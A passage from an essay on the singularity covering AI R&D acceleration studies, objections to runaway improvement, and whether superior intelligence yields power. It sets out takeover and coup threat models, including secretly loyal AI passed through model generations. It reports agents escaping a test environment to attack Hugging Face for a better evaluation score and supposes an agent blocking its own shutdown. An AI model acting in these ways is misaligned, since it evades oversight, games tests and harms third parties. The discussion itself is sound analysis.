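| 5th | 4 | 12 | 29 |
| 10th | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Total for all ten | 45 | 120 | 399 |

Progress accelerates if m is below 2 and slows without stopping if m is above 2. At exactly 2, the researchers' growing ability cancels out the growing difficulty of the research, and capability grows exponentially. The speed explosion is the extreme case in which research never gets harder, so m is 1. When m is 2.5, AI still becomes about a thousand times more capable, but this takes 33 years instead of less than four.

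As with Sandberg's two growth curves, noisy data could hide which kind of growth was under way for the first few doublings.

The model leaves out experiments. Suppose thinking and computing power matter equally to AI research, and a company gets no more computers. Doubling the thinking then produces only about 1.4 times as much research (the square root of 2), so progress fades unless m is below 1.4. If the company also doubles its computers, the threshold returns to 2, but this requires manufacturing more computers.

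### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops that differ in what the AI improves, and estimate the chance that each would make progress accelerate once AI had taken over the work. Their paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it |
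|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and ways of using a finished model | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to make a large stock of new chips | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots doing the mining, building and manufacturing | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 90% |

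They expect AI to take over software first. The work is done entirely on computers, and AI companies can study and record how their own staff do it. Chip engineers work at other companies and often learn from one another in person, so AI developers have less of their knowledge to train on. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

The slowest loop is the most likely to keep accelerating. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, and any improvements they make to robots add to that growth. Software progress is not guaranteed to keep accelerating, because researchers may run out of good ideas. But if it faded, better chips, or more of them, could restart it.

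The estimate for software is based on how much effort past improvements to AI programs took. Davidson and a colleague found that each doubling of the thinking put into software research brought about 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Counting the thinking as a running total makes m about 1.8, with a range from 1.2 to 5.7. Each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last if m is 1.8, but nearly three times as long if it is 5.7. The range runs from a rapid explosion to near-stagnation, which is why Davidson and colleagues put the odds at about even. Their percentages also leave out possible man-made obstacles, such as regulation or war.

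Even an explosion would eventually reach physical limits. By one estimate, software could improve by a factor of about 10 trillion before then. In recent years, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips. The software loop could therefore produce about four such jumps, and better chips could produce about two more.

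A software explosion might happen inside a few data centres without any new factories or consumer products. The chip production loop would involve building many mines, power stations and factories. Someone who watched for a singularity by counting new technologies could easily miss the software explosion and notice only the expansion of chip production, years later.

### METR's study of Anthropic

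The evaluator METR measured something close to the software loop at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

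The main measure was an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. The team compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on this index from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
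| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

Including unreleased models changes the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that anyone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks this interpretation no longer holds once the newer internal models are included.

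AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's own contributions to research. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation for the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of that acceleration, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. People were still in charge of the research. AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

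Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to estimate m. METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all point the same way.

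Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

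### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power. If software had supplied half of past progress and computing grew no faster than before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
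2. Software research needs experiments as well as thought. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers for experiments is unchanged, getting 2 to 3 times as much research done takes 4 to 9 times as much thought.
3. After months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so keeping up the new pace takes even more. Cotra settles on about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

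She compares the result to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This would help more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because assistants need instructions and cannot all work on the same step at once.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is striking, but such self-reports have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

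Cotra's second step assumes that the supply of computers for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did grow unusually fast, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more computers. He uses a model in which research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If both inputs quadrupled, output would quadruple, but the extra labour alone would raise it only about 2.1 times. By his calculation, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

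METR's finding about training does not address his point, because the computers that test ideas are a separate input from those that train the finished model. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. But a loop that needs ever more computers cannot run on software alone for long, because it comes to depend on chip factories, where the delays are much longer.

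The whole calculation describes one year, and a doubled pace over one year is consistent with either a low or a high m. Davidson and colleagues expect an initial speed-up whenever AI takes over a kind of research, whatever m is. Afterwards, progress accelerates further if m is low enough and slows down otherwise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours a low m, though Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

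### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR also tracks how long a task AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how long people take, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, or fail.

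In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster towards the end. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months increases the horizon about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

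A steady doubling time, however short, is ordinary exponential growth. The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is strong evidence that models' progress on these tasks is accelerating. It is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because developers have also put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but had too little early data to be sure.

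Research also requires people to decide which questions are worth asking, and nobody can check those decisions automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two attempts to test this judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. If an AI that chooses directions poorly can still help to double the pace of progress, people must be supplying much of the direction.

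Other sciences may gain less from the same help. If AI makes it quicker to come up with ideas, testing them can become the bottleneck. AI researchers can often relieve this bottleneck by buying computers, but a biologist with twice as many ideas still has to wait for the cells to grow, as Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism" implies. Faster AI research therefore does not mean that technology as a whole is speeding up as much, at least until AI can run laboratories or predict results well enough to make some experiments unnecessary.

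### Walsh's objections ten years on

Many arguments against runaway improvement predate all of this evidence. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh collected six of them in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then increase rapidly. He thought people might have to "painfully" program each advance themselves.

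The evidence from 2026 bears most directly on an objection he considered one of the strongest, that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Programs had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the learning method behind them, which human researchers had refined by hard work. People, too, can learn a new skill far more easily than they can learn to learn better. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it no longer is, because AI now does a large part of the work of improving AI. His distinction still holds in a narrower form, since people at Anthropic still had to lead the most important parts of the work.

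His point about diminishing returns, which Chalmers also took seriously, is still unresolved. Walsh cited Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought the study of the mind would run into a "complexity brake" because each advance requires more specialised knowledge than the last. Cotra agrees that ideas get harder to find. The disagreement is about whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. One year of doubled progress is too short to show that it will keep doing so.

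Walsh also objected that nothing makes human intelligence a special tipping point. The evidence supports him, but it does not make a runaway less likely. AI began to speed up research while it was still worse than people at choosing what to study, so acceleration did not require a machine that matched humans at everything. METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report for overlooking this possibility.

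He borrowed Vinge's fast-thinking dog to argue that speed is not intelligence. Cotra's bubble does not refute this, because the people inside it already know how to do research. His last two objections were that intelligence may have natural limits and that some problems are too complex for any computer. METR's findings are not evidence for or against either. But limits that apply to both people and computers would not keep people ahead. For example, no computer can work out perfect play in chess, yet computers have beaten the best human players for decades.

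Walsh also pointed out, as Hutter had, that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. He called this a mathematical quibble, but it has become more important. METR's figure of 1.9 has the same weakness, because a point on the index need not represent the same amount of ability at the top as at the bottom. The shorter doubling time for time horizons partly answers this objection, because it also shows faster progress on a different scale, hours of human work.

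### Faster progress and first place

AI progress has very probably accelerated on tasks with checkable answers. AI itself is probably an important reason, though Tadepalli's argument makes it uncertain how much of the acceleration it caused. This counts against the idea that technology follows a fixed curve regardless of who does the inventing. Kurzweil expected the overall rate of progress to double every ten years, and at Anthropic the rate roughly doubled in about one year. He could reply that one company's models are a small part of technology, and that his law always allowed for better tools speeding up the work of the people who make them.

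The two conceptions differ over whether AI remains a tool or becomes the leading researcher. A tool can speed up research without leading it, as the microscope does in biology. If all of Anthropic's AI systems stopped working tomorrow, its research would slow sharply, perhaps to below its pace before AI helped, because the easy ideas have already been found. But METR's findings suggest that the most important parts of training new models would falter if all the company's researchers left. So far, this is closer to what Vinge called intelligence amplification, in which people lead and machines multiply what they can do.

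People could also stop being the leading intelligence without any acceleration. In the model at m = 2.5, every doubling takes longer than the last, so a graph of AI progress would look reassuring. But the model assumes that AI does all the research from the start, and quite possibly the reason is that no person could do it as well. The pace of progress depends on how good the researchers are, how many there are, how many computers they have and how hard the remaining problems are, so one cannot tell from the pace alone which researchers are best.

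A fairer test would give an all-AI team and a human team the same question and computers, then have judges compare the results without knowing which team produced which. The experiment by Kapoor and colleagues came closest to this. The agents' papers failed, but the judges knew that AI had written them.

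## Whether the greatest intelligence would hold the most power

If an all-AI team won such a contest, it would be better at research, but the people who ran the contest would still decide what to do with the results. People who expect an intelligence transition often claim both that something will become more intelligent than people and that it will therefore decide what happens. In the series by Anissimov and Mijic, for example, Mijic argues that intelligence gave people control of the planet, so smarter-than-human intelligence should "wield immense power".

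Being the most capable does not necessarily put someone in control. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs understood them better than anyone else, but President Truman's government decided to drop them.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that writers have worked much harder on whether AI systems might gain great power than on whether people would lose theirs as a result. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes three kinds of loss:

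- Domination: AI systems illegitimately control what people do. A basketball coach also controls the players, but with their consent and for their benefit.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build good lives.
- Disenfranchisement: people no longer influence the direction of civilisation.

One kind of loss can happen without the others. For example, people might live comfortably and do as they liked from day to day but have no influence over the world's direction. Bales concludes that the most radical losses would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he thinks the case for expecting that is speculative.

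### From rabbits to power

Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his argument. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits ...".

However, a more intelligent being may serve a less intelligent one that it cares about. People feed their pet rabbits, and parents get up at night for babies who cannot yet speak. Whether Vinge's remark holds therefore depends on what the machine values.

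Greater intelligence does not guarantee complete control either. In 1859, a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and they soon overran much of the country. Australians built fences thousands of kilometres long and, in 1950, spread a virus that killed most of the rabbits. The survivors' descendants were more resistant, and Australia still has perhaps 200 million rabbits. People had overwhelming power over any particular rabbit but could not get the result they wanted. People facing a superhuman machine would also have an advantage over the rabbits, because they would have built the machine and chosen how to train it.

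Several more steps are therefore necessary to get from intelligence to power. Bales sets out the usual argument, though he doubts parts of it:

1. AI systems become better than people in many fields, and there are a great many of them.
2. People put them to work throughout the economy and the armed forces.
3. Some of them pursue goals, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them.
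4. Money, technology and influence help with almost any goal, so these systems try to get more of them.
5. They are capable enough, and already control enough, to succeed.
6. Nobody has a reliable way to give them goals that include respect for people, so they may use their power in harmful ways.

Bales guesses that AI will not seek power without limit, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Vinge was less hopeful about built-in rules, because he thought that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machine. But a company has little use for a brilliant machine that ignores its instructions, so competition also favours machines that can be controlled. The danger is greatest where owners cannot tell that they lack control.

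### The chess engine

Chess engines are a clear example of great ability without power. They have beaten the best human players for decades, but people still control the game and the engines. The International Chess Federation writes the rules and forbids players to consult an engine during a game, and a person can switch an engine off even when it is winning.

The usual reply is that a chess engine lacks generality and agency. Mijic used "intelligence" for every useful skill that people perform with their brains, including planning and dealing with other people. A chess engine has only one such skill. It pursues a goal, and will sacrifice its queen to reach it, but it can act only by making legal moves on the board, none of which affects the power switch. A general agent told to win the same game might consider bribing the opponent, breaking into the tournament's computers or preventing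 anyone from turning it off before the end.

This reply is right about chess engines, but it changes the original claim that the greatest intelligence would hold the most power simply by being the greatest. The new claim is that a system would gain power if it had the particular abilities that bring power, pursued goals in the wider world and had the means to act there. A program that answered scientific questions better than any expert, but did nothing between questions, would still be more like a chess engine than a ruler. However, people are already giving AI systems the means to act. Bales notes that these systems drive cars, trade shares and operate military drones.

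Even generality and agency together do not ensure power. All people have both, yet the cleverest rarely rule. The physicist Michael Nielsen made this point in 1998, noting that his fellow physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He added that people and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant form of life on Earth, because they mostly do not compete for the same things. A superhuman machine might likewise pursue goals that people do not.

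Feynman probably could not have taken over the country by cleverness alone, because he was one man and a president needs millions of supporters. He is an imperfect comparison, since a machine that could run in a billion copies might need far fewer supporters.

### Benford's objection

A machine also needs electricity, spare parts and somewhere to run. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, raised this problem in the first comment in Hanson's 1998 collection. He expected most of humanity to take no part in the singularity. A small group might advance beyond anyone else's understanding, but it would have to protect itself against "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity". Anyone who wanted physical power would therefore have to deal with everyone else.

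Benford reasoned that any singularity disappears once an equation includes a "resistive term". In the simplest equation for a child's swing, well-timed pushes send the swing higher without limit, but adding friction makes its height level off. He thought breakdowns and supply failures would similarly hold back a group that tried to leave humanity behind.

Nielsen replied on a mailing list that such interruptions might be only temporary and that a superintelligence might find ways around them. Vinge expected superhuman minds to have their own infrastructure before long.

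Benford's objection is therefore strongest while people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Davidson and colleagues expect chip production to be the last part of AI development that machines take over, so people could keep this power over machines for years after losing their lead in research. But a machine could need people without obeying them, as kings needed farmers. Dependence gives people power only if enough of them can refuse to work at the same time, and a machine with money could pay some people to do what others would not.

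### Who or what would be in charge

Benford imagined a small group moving ahead of the rest of humanity, while Vinge's remark about rabbits is about a machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes economies and governments that slowly stop needing people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a few people using obedient machines to take over a country.

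| Who or what holds power | Who expects or fears it | What it would mean for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| An independent machine | Good, Yudkowsky, Vinge | Anything from extinction to good care, depending on what the machine values |
| Augmented people | Kurzweil, and Vinge as a hope | Unaltered people depend on the goodwill of altered ones |
| A network of people and machines | Vinge on the internet, Kulveit and colleagues on institutions | Everyone may take part, but perhaps nobody can steer |
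| The company or state that controls the machines | Forethought | A few people rule and no longer need the rest |

Vinge considered all four at some point. In 1993 he called human extinction a possibility. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), he doubted that AI systems would exterminate people and thought the systems would be wise enough to keep people as a backup. People in that role may be safe, but they would have no say in decisions.

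The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, as in Kurzweil's merger. The altered people would treat the unaltered kindly, and might even let them appear to be "masters of godlike slaves", but the altered would hold the power. He thought even an internet that woke up together with all its users could look like a nightmare. He also proposed software to help a team work as a single mind, but warned that in politics it would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

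The two recent arguments depend on machines that can replace people at almost everything that matters to an economy or an army, but not on a sudden leap in intelligence. They are therefore about greater intelligence as well as the spread of a technology.

### A small group with loyal machines

Forethought's report, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins with the fact that even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would remove this check, even if the machines had no ambitions of their own and met Good's condition that a superhuman machine be docile.

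The report describes three ways this could happen:

- Open loyalty: during a crisis, an army buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty on, until the army buys systems that have it.
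- Exclusive access: a few people have much better AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy than anyone else.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a human worker. Each could work around the clock, about five times normal working hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain for the same work. A coup might take far fewer machines, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

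The main reply is that rivals would have powerful AI too. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that new capabilities spread quickly, first to competing companies and eventually to open models. Forethought answers that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI greatly speeds up research, a few months' head start could become an enormous lead.

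According to the forum post, fast diffusion is not reassuring, because it would let smaller groups cause serious disruption at a critical moment. But a group that can shut down a capital's electricity still can't govern the country unless people obey it or it has enough machines to do without them.

A coup might also fail to put its leader in charge. A reader of the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the leader would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI had other goals, the attempt would make it much easier for the AI to take over. Forethought accepts that the leader might hold power only until the AI seized it.

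### Losing power without a coup

Chess engines influence chess players without having any power over them. Grandmasters memorise openings that engines recommend, because those who ignore the advice tend to lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure throughout society, with much higher stakes.

They argue that people keep economies, cultures and governments roughly in line with human interests both through deliberate actions, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and it has to avoid giving orders that its soldiers would refuse. Even a harmful ideology has had to leave enough of its followers alive to spread it.

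If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, every employer and ministry has its own reason to use it, and those that don't will fall behind. People then earn less, pay less tax and matter less as customers, workers and soldiers. Earlier machines did not have this effect across the whole economy because they left people with other work to do. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know what to calculate. The change could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved followed its instructions.

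Repairing one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. Democracy can survive oil revenue, however. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily.

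People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. Suppose their income grew by 3% a year while the whole economy, including the part that served only machines, grew by 10%. After 30 years people would be about 2.4 times as rich, but their share of the economy would have fallen from 100% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

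Davidson gives the main reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work but owns nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest it for them, so the human share of the economy need not fall. Most of the money and power might end up with a few people, but Davidson does not see why those few would lose it too. Only a few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies, and if their AI were honest, it could warn them of the danger and help them agree on how to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

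Kulveit has answered that people can keep formal power but lose real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. A ministry's AI might similarly serve the ministry rather than the minister. The paper also cites an argument that owning capital would not be enough to keep power, since England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

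These examples support the idea that power can be lost slowly, but not that it is lost quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded one English king, and its allies drove out another. Power also passed to other people, so the examples fit Davidson's prediction at least as well as Kulveit's. For most people, the difference between the two predictions may matter less than it seems, because they would lose the influence that came from being needed whether a few dozen owners stayed in control or nobody did.

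Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the loss of power but none that slows it down. He thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause a major upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that companies would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance and automated police could make protest ineffective. But people could start to resist much earlier, while governments still relied on human police.

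### AI as something people own

On the technology-series view, AI is a product that people own and use, like a car or a phone. This describes a chess engine well, but a list of products does not show who commands them. Suppose two countries each buy a million identical military robots. In one country, the robots take orders from thousands of officers and refuse illegal commands, while in the other they obey only the president. Both countries have acquired the same technology, but the second country's president could use it to quickly abolish parliament.

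People can own shares in a company without being able to run it or understand what it does. Their ownership is a legal claim, which is worth something because courts and police enforce it. If machines did the work of the courts and police, people's claim to own the machines would depend on the machines.

Counting new products would not reveal gradual disempowerment either, because people could have better goods every year while their share of the economy shrank.

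A supporter of the technology-series view could answer that new technologies, such as printing and firearms, have always moved power from some people to others. That is true, and it covers one part of Forethought's argument, that the people who control the machines gain power over those who do not. But rulers still depended on soldiers to use firearms, while a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to persuade anyone to fire.

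## What each conception leads people to expect and do

Someone who hears that the singularity will come in 2045 may picture machines overtaking people then. Kurzweil, who chose the date, expects that to happen around 2029. People can therefore agree on a date for the singularity but prepare for different things, because they use the word for different events.

### Dates

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if a greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years. Vinge defined the singularity as the creation of this intelligence, and he thought the human era might end within months or even days of it.

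Kurzweil expects AI to be able to do anything a person can by 2029, and the singularity to arrive in 2045. In his 2005 book he chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence produced in that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He therefore places the singularity at a late stage of growth, when people have largely merged with machines.

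Vinge and Kurzweil nearly agree about when machines will overtake people, because Kurzweil expects machines to surpass people soon after matching them. If machine intelligence then doubles every year, it grows about 65,000-fold between 2029 and 2045. Someone who combined Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, with Vinge's definition of it would conclude that people will remain the most capable intelligence for almost two more decades, which neither man predicted.

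People used growth curves to predict the dates of future changes before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 after studying how quickly coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

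Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI seems to depend less on his hardware curve than he suggests. He told Science Friday in 2024 that he had expected human-level ability to take about a trillion calculations per second. In 2001, his estimate for the brain was 20,000 times higher. That difference is about 14 doublings, or about 21 years at the pace of his chart, yet he kept the same date. He may have been counting different kinds of calculation. But by the lower figure, a person's worth of computing power already cost less than eight dollars in 2024. If that figure is right, AI no longer lacked hardware, and a hardware curve could not be used to predict when whatever else it needed would arrive.

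Surveys give very different dates depending on the question. In polls from August, reported in Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026), 91% of the company's staff who responded and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader milestone, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests.

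| Who made the forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Progress accelerates without limit | By 2025 |
| Vinge | A greater-than-human intelligence appears | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | AI can do anything a person can | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | People have merged with far more powerful machines | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats leading professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050 |

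Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how quickly it would improve. This fits Fisher and Severini's argument that disputes over AI's future depend mostly on beliefs about how technology develops, and less on knowledge of the technology itself. However, the staff can see unreleased models, and they benefit if AI succeeds, so better information and wishful thinking could both have affected their answers.

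Neither survey separates the two conceptions. A Nobel-level discovery could come from an AI that leads the research or from a tool that human scientists direct. The occupations question is closer to one about when machines will overtake people, but the experts answered it in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

### Signs to watch for

Vinge listed several symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached:

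- Automation replaces higher and higher-level jobs, so that a shrinking elite does the truly productive work.
- Radical ideas become commonplace sooner. He thought this had once taken decades and was down to about eighteen months by 1993, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.
- Other artists run into the problem that novelists had met first. He had already heard comic book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.
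- The event that sets off the singularity surprises even the researchers, who believe they are only adjusting some parameters.

The first three signs would also appear if human inventors kept making better tools at an increasing rate, so they point to a singularity on either view. Only the last is specific to the arrival of a new mind, and it would come too late to serve as a warning.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to do better in an evaluation. Elon Musk wrote that the world was in the singularity. The analyst Brian Jackson replied that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity, and that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The agents were still working on a task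 that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

Jackson's test measures independence rather than intelligence. A computer worm can spread beyond its author's control without being intelligent, as Robert Morris's did in 1988. A machine that was better at design than every engineer and did exactly as it was told would fail Jackson's test but meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

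People who hold the technology-series view might look for signs of a singularity in economic growth, but Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, does not expect growth figures to be reliable. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (Sanders, 2026) describes an interview released on 6 December 2026 in which Altman called AI "massively deflationary" and said that society would get much richer even though GDP might go down. GDP adds up what people pay for things. If AI cuts the price of legal advice from $500 to $1, people can get much more advice while spending less. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but they struggle to do so when a product is new or free. Altman may be right, but anyone who accepts his argument loses one of the few ways to find out that a promised boom has not happened.

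The word "superintelligence" has also become a less useful sign of what a system can do. On 29 September 2026, an executive order told American federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the order did not change the legal definition of AI. An official document could therefore now call a program that sorts tax forms Super Intelligence, although the program is far from a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A headline about a government department adopting Super Intelligence may refer only to ordinary software.

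### What people can predict

The unpredictability thesis came partly from Vinge's experience as a novelist. He said that writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place unimaginable technology millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable quite soon.

In 1998 Hanson asked Vinge to disown the idea that the singularity is a wall beyond which people cannot foresee the future. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He thought the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead people looked, as it always had.

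Bostrom's reply in the same discussion went further. He argued that a superintelligence might make some parts of the future easier to foresee:

1. People will create the superintelligence, so they can influence what it values.
2. It will have very advanced technology, so it will be able to make the world fit those values.
3. It will not abandon its basic values just because it is intelligent. Rebelling in favour of some worthier goal is at most a human tendency.
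4. Someone who knows which values its creators will give it therefore knows roughly where the world is heading.

Bostrom compared the possible futures to railway tracks, each leading to the state of the world that best satisfies one set of values. He thought some predictions could be made without knowing those values. For example, he expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought economics would help to predict the behaviour of competing superintelligences.

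He also saw limits to this. Even if people knew that a superintelligence wanted to create as much pleasure as possible, they might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would do it, or imagine what living in such a world would be like.

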